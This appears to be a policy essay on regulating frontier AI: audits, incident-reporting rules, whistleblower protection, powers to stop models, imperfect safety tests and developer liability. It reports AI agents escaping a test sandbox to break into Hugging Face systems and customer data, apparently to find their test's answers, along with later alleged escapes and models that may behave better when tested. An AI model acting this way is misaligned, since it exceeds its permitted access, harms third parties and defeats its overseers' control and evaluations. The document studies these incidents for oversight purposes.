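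The auditors also lack an agreed standard. The Illinois law requires them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for financial statements, but nothing equally settled exists for checking whether a model is secure against misuse. In 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, a nonprofit founded by OpenAI's former policy adviser Miles Brundage, proposed graded assurance levels that indicate how much access an auditor had and how much confidence the result deserves. These would help readers distinguish a brief review of documents from a thorough investigation.

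King wants Congress to invest in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that develops tests for AI models, so that private verifiers can share its methods. The June draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for it. New York has opened a centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, that will evaluate advanced systems independently and help the state review frameworks, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Public centres could also train future auditors, which is manageable because only a handful of companies will need audits in 2028.

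### What developers must report, and when

An audit covers a whole year, while an incident report covers a single event and should arrive soon after it. The three state laws define a "critical safety incident" in almost identical words but set different deadlines for reporting one.

| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, since January 2026 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services |
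| New York, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has reason to believe, that one occurred | New AI office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer has reason to believe that one occurred | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| EU, under the code of practice | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
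| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Critical incident | 24 hours | Commerce Department |

In all three states, a developer that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury must also tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Under New York's guidance, this warning does not replace the 72-hour report (Infobae, *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas*, 2026). The Illinois statute postpones only the framework and audit duties until 2028, although National Law Review's summary gives that date for incident reporting.

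A reporting deadline depends on when the reporting period starts as well as how long it lasts. Suppose a developer has good reason on 1 March to believe that a critical incident has occurred, and confirms it on 15 March. In New York and Illinois the report would be due on 4 March. In California the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only when it confirmed it, and that the report is therefore due on 30 March.

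The EU defines a serious incident more broadly, as one that directly or indirectly leads to death, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. The AI Act requires a report "without undue delay", and the code of practice gives its signatories two days to report disrupted infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

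The state reporting duties apply to every frontier developer, although, as with other breaches, only large ones can be fined.

### Was the Hugging Face intrusion reportable?

In July 2026, agents driven by OpenAI models left a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face later traced about 17,600 actions by the agents between 9 and 13 July. It believed the agents were looking for the solutions to their test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI publicly acknowledged its part on 21 July.

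California's law was the only one of the three state laws in force. Its definition in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives four grounds for a report:

| Ground | Does it fit? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury | No. The known access was to datasets, and nobody was hurt. |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | Very probably not. The conduct fits, because an unsupervised cyberattack is on the statute's list, but the harm was nowhere near 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. |
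| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt. |
| A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | Uncertain. |

Only the deception ground requires no injury or damage. It applies if the model used deceptive techniques against its developer outside a test designed to elicit this behaviour, and showed a materially increased catastrophic risk.

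The agents got around OpenAI's controls, but the state would need evidence that they also deceived OpenAI by hiding or disguising what they were doing. The exception for tests probably does not apply. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes OpenAI as saying the models were "being internally tested on a benchmark of cyber capabilities". That test was designed to elicit hacking within a closed environment, not deception of OpenAI. As for increased risk, an unsupervised attack on a real company is at least some evidence that a much worse one is possible.

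California's Office of Emergency Services took the view that no report was due. That is clearly right on the grounds that require injury and very probably right on catastrophic harm, but whether the deception ground applied depends on the agents' records. If a report was required and OpenAI discovered its involvement no later than 21 July, the deadline was 5 August at the latest, two weeks after OpenAI told the public.

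New York's and Illinois's laws would have led to the same result, because they use the same definition. Their shorter, 72-hour deadline would have made a report due by 24 July, but it applies only to incidents that meet the definition. RAISE originally had a wider definition, which by Mondaq's account covered events that demonstrably increased the risk of "critical harm", even if nobody had yet suffered it. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably have met that definition.

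A report was more clearly due in Europe. OpenAI had signed the EU code, which treats cyberattacks as serious cybersecurity breaches, so a report would have been due within five days, by 26 July. OpenAI could have invoked the AI Act's exclusion for testing before release, but CBS News reports that one of the two models had already been released, which makes it harder to exclude the whole event.

The later incidents show the same weakness in the American definition. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control before the lawsuit but had told investigators of more than 80. IBTimes UK stresses that these were not 80 successful attacks and that the allegations are unproven. If the figure is right, the state learned far more by investigating one company than from its incident-reporting law. The escape of 20 September caused no reported injury either,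 so it too would be reportable only if the agent had deceived OpenAI and shown a greater risk of catastrophe.

A better rule would require a report whenever a model leaves its test environment and reaches someone else's systems, even if it does no damage. Aviation authorities similarly collect reports of near misses because they would learn too little from crashes alone. This rule would produce more reports, many of them trivial, but a regulator could easily read 80 a year from one company.

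### Who sees the reports?

The public will learn little from the reports companies file, because all three states exempt them from public records requests. California can share them with legislators and the governor, but even those versions may omit what companies call trade secrets, according to CalMatters (2025). Officials must instead publish yearly summaries without names, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

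Keeping detailed reports confidential can help prevent attackers from learning how to repeat an incident, and INPO's experience suggests that companies are more candid in private. But because there are so few developers, a summary that hides the company's identity may have to leave out most of what happened.

Large developers must also send each state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These confidential summaries might reveal a dangerous pattern that no single incident report would. They cover only the company's assessments, though, so a developer that didn't treat an escape as a catastrophic risk might not mention it.

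### Protection for employees

Audits and incident reports rely heavily on what the company chooses to record. An employee who saw what happened can correct the record, but only if they can disclose it without losing their job.

SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, when they report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the frontier AI law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, update the employee monthly and report to directors quarterly. A director accused in a disclosure does not receive it.

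The California law gives employees strong protection once a case reaches court. If it is shown that retaliation was probably a factor in a dismissal, for example, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Employees who win can recover their lawyers' fees, and a judge can order temporary relief before the trial.

Illinois copied California's definition of a covered employee and added its own emergency management agency to the list of recipients. Its act omits California's court procedures and creates no private right to sue. But Illinois also amended its general Whistleblower Act, which lets employees sue, to protect any employee who in good faith discloses a violation of the AI law. New York's act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general labour law partly fills the gap by protecting employees, former employees and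 independent contractors who report illegal or dangerous conduct.

An engineer who maintains training computers might notice that an agent has reached another company's network. She may not be a covered employee under California's SB 53, though the state's general whistleblower law would still protect her if she reported a suspected violation to the authorities. She would also have to know what the violation was. If the escape was not a critical safety incident, her employer broke no law by keeping quiet about it, and she might have to argue that the company had ignored its safety framework. SB 53 would not protect her if she went to a newspaper.

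European law goes further on both points. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors, job applicants and former staff. It also protects some disclosures to the press, for example when the authorities have failed to act on a report or the public is in imminent danger. In the United States, a bill introduced by Senator Chuck Grassley in May 2025 would give AI workers federal protection, including when they report dangers that don't involve a violation of existing law.

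## Approval before release and powers to stop a model

A regulator that learns of a dangerous model from an audit, an incident report or an employee also needs the legal power to stop it. Legislatures can grant this power in two forms. Under an approval power, nobody may release a model until an authority agrees. An intervention power lets the authority restrict or withdraw a model after release, but developers don't need its approval beforehand. The EU has an intervention power because it can take a model off the market, while the three American state laws grant neither power.

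### Who has to prove what

An approval power requires the developer to show that its model is safe enough, whereas an intervention power requires the authority to show that the model is dangerous enough. The difference matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a developer wants to release a model on 1 June, and early tests suggest but don't prove that it could help an amateur shut down a power grid. The authority needs six months to find out. If release requires approval, nobody outside the company can use the model until December, but if the authority can only intervene, everybody can use it during the investigation. A slow authority therefore harms would-be users of safe models when approval is required, and victims of dangerous models when it is not.

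Legislators can blur this distinction. If an approval law lets a product go ahead when the authority misses a deadline, an overworked authority approves products by default. A temporary stop order has the opposite effect, because it lets the authority halt a product before proving its case.

Intervention also works only if someone can still undo the release. A company can, within minutes, switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot get back copies of weights it has published. The case for requiring approval before release is therefore much stronger when a company plans to publish the weights.

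### Drug approval in the United States

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid version of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, dissolved in a poisonous industrial solvent. The company had not tested the mixture for toxicity. More than 100 people died, many of them children. Selling an untested drug was legal, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the bottles only because the company had called the product an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol.

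Congress responded with a 1938 law that required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected or extended the period. In September 1960 the Merrell company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought the evidence was poor and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60 days each time. In late 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew the drug after doctors linked it to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 children worldwide, but only 17 known cases were American. If Kelsey had been less persistent, the drug could have reached the US market without the FDA ever deciding that it was safe.

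The 1962 amendments ended automatic approval and required companies to prove, with controlled studies, that a drug works. An official can hardly judge whether a drug's risks are acceptable without knowing its benefits, so this requirement made sense even though the amendments were a response to thalidomide, which had failed on safety.

The clearest benefit of the efficacy rule came from applying it to older drugs. By 1984 the FDA had reviewed 3,443 products from the 1938–62 period and judged nearly a third of them (1,051) ineffective, though they had passed a safety review.

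The drawbacks are harder to measure. In a 1973 study, the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year before the amendments to about 16 afterwards. He estimated that the net loss to patients was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug purchases. But the decline had started before 1962, and some of the missing drugs would have been useless. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas later compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. New drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. On that comparison, American regulation might have halved the number of new drugs per dollar, and other causes explain the rest of the decline.

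A 1992 law gives better evidence on the harm caused by delay alone, because it sped up review without changing the standard of proof. Companies began paying fees, and the FDA hired more reviewers and accepted target dates for its decisions. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that the FDA approved under the new system and later withdrew led to the loss of at most 56,000. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that drugs approved just before the target date were more likely to have serious safety problems later, although FDA staff disputed some of the data.

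The most attractive feature of this system for AI is that it made companies produce evidence. Few ran rigorous trials until they had to do so to sell a drug. But the FDA could demand controlled trials because scientists already knew how to run them, and no test of a frontier model is comparably reliable. Developers also keep changing their models and the tools the models can use, whereas a drug stays chemically the same after approval, so an approval law for AI would have to specify which changes require a new review.

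### The Boeing 737 MAX

How well an approval power works depends on the officials who use it, and they may know less about the product than the company does. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an aircraft design before the aircraft can carry passengers, has long dealt with this by delegating work to manufacturers' employees. At Boeing, a few dozen FAA staff supervised around 1,500 employees who did certification work on the agency's behalf.

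The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled in some steep climbs. Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down automatically by moving the horizontal tail. Boeing's safety assessment for the FAA described a system that could move the tail by 0.6 degrees. During testing, Boeing raised this to 2.5 degrees and extended the system to low speeds. The officials who decided on pilot training did not know about the change and agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The software also relied on a single sensor and could activate repeatedly.

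The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia and killed 189 people. The same system brought down Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 on 10 March 2019, killing 157.

The FAA failed to catch the 737 MAX's flaw before approving it, then failed to ground the aircraft between the first crash and the second. In December 2018 an internal FAA analysis estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency issued instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. Two days after the Ethiopian crash, when China and many other countries were already grounding the MAX, the FAA said it had found "no basis" for doing so. It grounded the aircraft the next day. Once a product is in use, officials tend to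 want proof that they should stop it, and that proof may come from another accident.

Congress reformed the system in December 2020 with a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about systems like MCAS, including changes made during certification. The FAA must approve the individual employees who act for it at large manufacturers, and it may not delegate decisions on new critical features until it has checked the assumptions behind them, such as how quickly pilots will react. Supervisors who pressure these employees face penalties. The law kept delegation because the FAA could not replace all of these employees' expertise.

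Commercial flying is still very safe, probably in part because of certification, so the MAX is a poor argument against approval in general. It does suggest that an AI authority with few experts could approve summaries of tests it does not understand. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would be more independent than Boeing's delegates, since they could not be the developer's own staff. But a verifier that did not know about a late change to a model would make the same mistake as the FAA.

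### The US restrictions of June 2026

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 invited developers to give the federal government early access to their most capable models. The scheme was voluntary, and the order expressly disclaimed any authority to require licences or preclearance, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) puts the access period at up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners, down from 90 in a May draft.

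Ten days later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, two models already in use. This included foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Bloomberg saw a copy of the letter, which threatened criminal and civil penalties and was to apply "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

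Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not separate American users from foreign ones at short notice, although the letter did not tell it to cut off Americans. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get around the model's safeguards, for Fable 5. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

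Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that, by the administration's account, Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaking and Anthropic had failed to respond seriously. Neither Anthropic nor the administration has published enough technical evidence for outsiders to judge who was right.

Lutnick's second letter, on 26 June, allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign staff, but kept the restriction on Fable 5. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June and Anthropic restored access the next day, according to The News' *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*. Most customers had been without the models for about 19 days.

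OpenAI's case was legally different. On 26 June it limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners because the government had asked it to, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access*. Kundu, in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, calls this a directive and reports that the administration would approve customers case by case. But no legal order to OpenAI has become public, and OpenAI described a request. The government had just shut down a competitor's best models, though, so OpenAI may not have felt free to refuse. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but he disliked "the government picking the customers".

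### Was the Anthropic order lawful?

The 12 June letter relied on two export control provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown in Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department tell a particular company it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach foreign military intelligence.

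The department had to stretch both provisions, since neither was written with chatbots in mind. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using software remotely, without receiving the code, is not an export. A bill pending in Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought it had none. The military intelligence regulation also names particular countries, including China and Russia, while the letter covered all foreign nationals. Mayer Brown does think the models' reported hacking abilities give the department some factual basis for its concern.

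On 18 June four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick a dozen questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked which laws he relied on, whether the department had followed the public notice process for identifying emerging technologies, what evidence it had, and whether it had tested competing models the same way. They also asked what Anthropic had to do to get the restriction lifted. A company under such an order would need to know that first, but the letter of 12 June apparently did not include this information.

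One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued, arguing that the order exceeded the department's powers. It had few other arguments because the 2018 act exempts most export control decisions from the ordinary rules of judicial review. A court can review whether the department had the power to act, but generally not whether it used that power reasonably. The department then lifted the controls within weeks, which may leave the court little to decide.

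The intervention became something like an approval system. Anthropic's models were already on sale, but from 12 June the company had to obtain permission without knowing the standard or the deadline. ARI calls the two June actions a de facto licensing scheme. The main argument for such broad discretion is speed. If the jailbreak had let foreign intelligence services break into American infrastructure, a government that waited for Congress would have acted far too late. But this discretion also lets officials punish a company they dislike or spare one they favour. It does not consolidate safety progress either, since the restriction ended on 30 June and left no rule for the next model.

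### Rule-based powers in the bills

Five weeks after four members questioned Lutnick, two of them, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, proposed the FRONTIER Act, as Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* reports. The bill's section on emergency orders would answer many of the letter's questions in advance.

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model over an "imminent catastrophic risk", starting with a provisional order that would last at most 45 days. He would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but could skip this in an urgent case. The order would have to describe the danger and state the conditions for lifting it. A final order would last 90 days and require a written finding with its factual basis. The Secretary could renew it only by making a new finding.

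If Lutnick had issued a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act on 12 June, Anthropic would have had until 22 June to ask for a hearing, where Lutnick would have had to show "adequate evidence" for the order. Congress would have received a copy within three days. The order could have lasted until 27 July, and courts could not have reviewed it until a final order replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. The whole 19-day shutdown could therefore still have happened without a judge examining the evidence.

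The bill's definition of an emergency is also broader than the word "imminent" suggests. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk need only be "foreseeable and material". Read literally, this covers a present risk of distant harm, so a model that might help somebody build a biological weapon in three years could qualify today. A court might instead give "imminent" its ordinary meaning, but a Secretary who wanted to act early would have a reasonable argument.

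The bill also makes emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This is meant to prevent improvised restrictions, but it covers only restrictions imposed because of that risk. Lutnick's letter cited export control law and foreign military intelligence. A future Secretary could cite the same grounds and argue that the limit does not apply.

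Disobeying an order could bring a fine of up to $10 million a day. The $47 billion company from the earlier examples takes in about $129 million a day, so it could afford the fine. Two other provisions are stronger deterrents. A court would have to order compliance once the government proved a violation, and anyone who wilfully violated an order could face up to ten years in prison.

Other proposals place the burden of proof elsewhere.

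Anthropic's draft bill, which it confirmed in October, would let the government block a model only with a judge's approval, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The government would therefore have to make its case before stopping the model. This would protect developers better against a repeat of what happened in June, and judges can act within hours in an emergency. But a judge would have to assess unfamiliar technical evidence quickly, and a cautious one might refuse to act without clear proof. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

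Three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, have been negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care on developers of the most advanced models and let the government block unsafe releases. A company could challenge a block in federal court. As of 14 September, the senators had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. They were also debating whether the Commerce Secretary could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, as Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports. This would be less strict than requiring approval, because a developer could release its model without permission, but it would have to provide the proof if the Secretary asked.

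The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act goes furthest. Sanders and Casar summarise it in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* as a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI development until a new federal agency is running and has clear rules and review processes. Companies that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty" and individuals up to 20 years in prison. If the agency were slow, the pause would continue, and a president could prolong it by leaving the agency without staff.

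The ban also depends on defining superintelligence, which is difficult. According to the summary, superintelligence includes any system that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that can easily be modified to do so. Some people would say existing models already qualify. Crowell & Moring describe the bill's criteria differently, listing the ability to speed up AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation and keep running when a human tries to shut the system down. If any one of these were enough, the agents that broke into Hugging Face would probably have counted as superintelligence.

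| Power | Who decides | What justifies stopping a model | If the authority does nothing more |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 export controls | Commerce Secretary | A national security risk, with no public explanation | The restriction continues |
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | The order lapses after 45 or 90 days |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, when the government asks | Imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | The model stays available |
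| Senate draft | The government, with court review | The model is unsafe; details undecided | Apparently, the model stays available |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, then a new agency | Being advanced AI, until the agency has rules | The pause continues |

### What an imperfect test can do

All of these powers depend on someone being able to tell dangerous models from safe ones. Suppose developers want to release 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous, and a test catches 80 percent of the dangerous models but wrongly flags 10 percent of the safe ones. An authority that stops every flagged model would stop 8 dangerous models and 9 safe ones, and would let through 2 dangerous models and 81 safe ones.

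Blocking every flagged model would reduce the share of dangerous models among those released from 10 percent to about 2.4 percent (2 of 83). But only 8 of the 17 flagged models (47 percent) are dangerous, so a flagged model is slightly more likely to be safe than dangerous. What happens to all 17 therefore depends on the burden of proof. If the authority must show that a model is more likely than not to be dangerous, the test alone is not enough, and every flagged model stays on the market. If the developer must show that its model is at least 95 percent likely to be safe, every flagged model fails and the other 83 pass.

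Whether the authority should act on the test depends on the costs of the two mistakes. Let D be the expected harm from releasing a dangerous model, and d the cost of stopping a safe one. Compared with releasing everything, stopping the flagged models is worthwhile if

8D > 9d, which means D > 1.125d

Stopping all 100 models would prevent the last two dangerous releases but also block another 81 safe ones. It beats relying on the test only if

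2D > 81d, which means D > 40.5d

Suppose stopping a safe model costs $1 billion, and a dangerous model has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. Then D is $10 billion, or 10 times d, and the authority should use the test. If the chance is 5 percent, D is 50 times d, and a general pause does better. Much of the disagreement between supporters of a pause and supporters of case-by-case powers is about numbers like these, which nobody knows. A long pause would also raise d, because the public would lose the models altogether instead of getting them late.

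If only one model in 100 were dangerous, the test would flag about 11 models, and on average fewer than one of them would be dangerous. An authority could retest the flagged models before acting. In the original example, a second, independent test with the same error rates would on average flag 6.4 of the 8 dangerous models and 0.9 of the 9 safe ones, so 88 percent of the models flagged twice would be dangerous. But the number of dangerous models getting through would rise from 2 to 3.6. Real tests are also unlikely to be independent, since a safe model that looks dangerous in one test may look dangerous in the next for the same reason.

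The error rates here are invented, and the true rates for frontier models are unknown. The true rates could rise as models improve, because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in use.

### Harm before release

Approval at release does not prevent harm from a model that has not yet been released. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, involved an unreleased model and happened during a test, so even a perfect release test in August would have come a month too late. A developer could also use an unreleased model to speed up its own research, or lose it to theft, without asking for approval.

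Merrell never received FDA approval to sell thalidomide, but it gave the drug to more than 1,000 American doctors as an experimental treatment. Seventeen American children were born with defects caused by the drug, several of them to women who had taken these samples. The FDA gained control over experimental use after 1962. Today a company must send the FDA its plan and safety data before testing a new drug on people, then wait 30 days. If the FDA does not object, the trial can begin without explicit approval, but the agency can halt it later. The system therefore combines a required review period before testing with a power to stop testing once it has begun.

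A similar rule for AI could require developers to notify an authority before they start the largest training runs or give a new model's agents internet access. The authority would have a month to object. Developers run a great many experiments, so covering all of them would be a serious burden, and a badly chosen trigger for notification could also delay safety research. The rule would be more manageable if it covered only a few large runs a year at a handful of companies.

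The FRONTIER Act has no such waiting period, but its emergency orders would cover development and internal use as well as release. The Secretary would also be more likely to learn of a problem than officials in the three states, because the bill makes any loss of control of a frontier model reportable, even if nobody is hurt. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

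Even so, orders would often arrive too late to stop fast-moving agents. No official could have written and served one in the two hours before OpenAI's staff intervened in the alleged escape of 20 September. According to Crowell & Moring, the AI Kill Switch Act that Representative Ted Lieu plans to push would require companies to maintain the technical ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. For an escape like the one in September, the first requirement would matter more than the power to order a shutdown, especially if the law also required the shutdown to happen automatically when an agent leaves its test environment.

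## Liability and insurance

People harmed by a model can sue its developer for damages, whereas a shutdown order does not compensate them. The court has to decide what the developer should have done, which gives other developers a financial reason to do it. Good practice can thus become a legal standard without a new statute. Because victims enforce the standard by suing, a government cannot weaken it just by leaving an agency's posts vacant.

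### Reasonable care

Most of these lawsuits would probably rest on negligence. A victim must generally prove a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, a legally recognised injury, and a causal link between the failure and the injury (Keith, *Panel*, 2026). Under strict liability, by contrast, a defendant pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The law professor Ryan Calo expects that courts that see AI as socially useful will not impose strict liability on its makers under current law, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026).

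The best-known test of reasonable care comes from the American judge Learned Hand, in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. With B for the burden of a precaution, P for the probability of an accident without it and L for the loss, omitting the precaution is negligent if

B < P·L

Suppose outside testing of a model would cost $20 million and cut the chance of a $1 billion accident from 3 percent to 0.5 percent. The testing would prevent $25 million of expected harm, more than it costs, so skipping it would be negligent. (The British "grossly disproportionate" standard for offshore platforms is stricter.) Courts rarely have such exact numbers, so they also look at what competent firms in the same trade do.

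### The tugs without radios

Hand had already considered how much weight to give a trade's usual practices. In March 1928, the tugs *Montrose* and *Hooper* were towing coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York when a gale off New Jersey sank two of the barges. In *The T. J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) recounts that the trial judge found the tugs unseaworthy because they had no working radio receivers, which would have brought storm warnings in time for them to take shelter. The crews had private sets on board, but these did not work.

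Only one towing line supplied its tugs with radios, so the owner of the *Hooper* had followed most of the trade. Judge Hand still ruled against the owner. In a passage reproduced in Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, he wrote that a "whole calling may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices" and that courts must have the last word on what is required. A suitable receiver was cheap, fairly reliable and obviously useful. There was also no settled custom against radios. Some operators had them and others did not, which was enough for Hand to conclude that the others were "too slack".

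The case concerned seaworthiness, a shipowner's duty to provide a vessel fit for its voyage, but later courts applied the reasoning to negligence in general. In 1974 Washington State's Supreme Court relied on that reasoning to hold eye doctors liable for not giving a patient under 40 a simple glaucoma test, although the profession did not routinely test people that young. The next year the state legislature passed a law to restore the profession's own standard. A standard set by judges can therefore survive an industry's objections, but a legislature can override it.

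### Safety frameworks as evidence

No court appears to have applied this reasoning to an AI safety framework yet, but one might. Suppose developer A's published framework requires any model with strong hacking abilities to stay on an isolated network until outside experts have tested its safeguards. Developer B has no such rule, and its agent escapes and shuts down a hospital's computers. The hospital could use A's framework to show that the precaution was known, and A's record of following it to show that it was affordable. B might answer that the test is unreliable or that its own models work differently. Both answers could be reasonable, because a test of a model is much less dependable than a radio.

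A's framework could also hurt A. If A skipped its own test and caused the same accident, the hospital would show the jury A's broken promise. How much that would matter depends on the state. New York's highest court held in 2005, in *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera*, that breaking an internal rule is not even evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. California courts presume negligence when a defendant violated a statute and so caused the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks, so a victim might invoke this presumption, though perhaps only after a catastrophe, since that is the harm the act addresses.

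A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to promise only what it is certain to deliver. This gives limited protection, because victims can still point to a competitor's practices. The greater danger is that all developers cut back together. A court could still find the whole industry too lax, but victims would need expert witnesses to prove that a precaution nobody used was practical.

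### Immunity in exchange for certification

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues that courts are the wrong place to write standards for AI development. Judges and juries have no particular expertise in AI, and the peculiar facts of the first few cases would shape the rules. Most cases settle or are dismissed, so they give other courts little guidance. Only about half of the money awarded reaches victims. Ball also notes that in the 1980s, uncertainty about liability left American vaccine makers, day-care providers and towns struggling to find insurance.

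Ball's main concern is harm caused by customers who misuse a model. Nobody can sue the phone company over a fraud committed by phone, and Ball thinks AI will become a similarly basic technology, with so many possible misuses that almost any could count as foreseeable. The comparison is persuasive, but a developer has more control than a phone company. It can train a model to refuse dangerous requests and can monitor for suspicious use, and Ball wants developers to do both.

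He proposes a safe harbour, which is legal protection for a company that meets set conditions. A government commission would license private bodies to write safety standards and audit developers every year. Joining would be voluntary. A certified developer would be immune from tort claims, meaning civil claims for wrongful harm, when someone else misused its model, but would lose this immunity if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The immunity would not cover a model that escaped from the developer's own test, so OpenAI would still have been exposed to claims over Hugging Face.

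The main objection to immunity is that it removes the legal incentive to exceed the certified standard. Suppose a certified developer discovers a safeguard that costs $10 million and would prevent $30 million of expected harm from misuse, but the standard does not require it. Under ordinary negligence law, a court could hold the developer liable for leaving the safeguard out. With immunity, the developer would avoid that liability unless the omission amounted to gross negligence, an exception that applies only in extreme cases. The developer might still add the safeguard to protect its reputation.

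Like King, Ball relies partly on competition to improve the standards. To discourage developers from choosing the most lenient certifier, the government could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, which would end the immunity of every developer it had certified. But officials may hesitate to use this penalty because it would also punish developers who did nothing wrong.

Ball also suggests weaker versions. One would limit immunity to smaller incidents, such as those with less than $500 million in property damage. Another would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care but let the victim prove otherwise. This presumption would answer the objection better, because a victim could still point to the missing $10 million safeguard, but fewer developers might join. Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2025 bill offered a narrower immunity, covering only AI that licensed professionals use.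 To receive it, developers would have to publish a model card and key design specifications, according to PYMNTS.

### Suing over a hack in the United States

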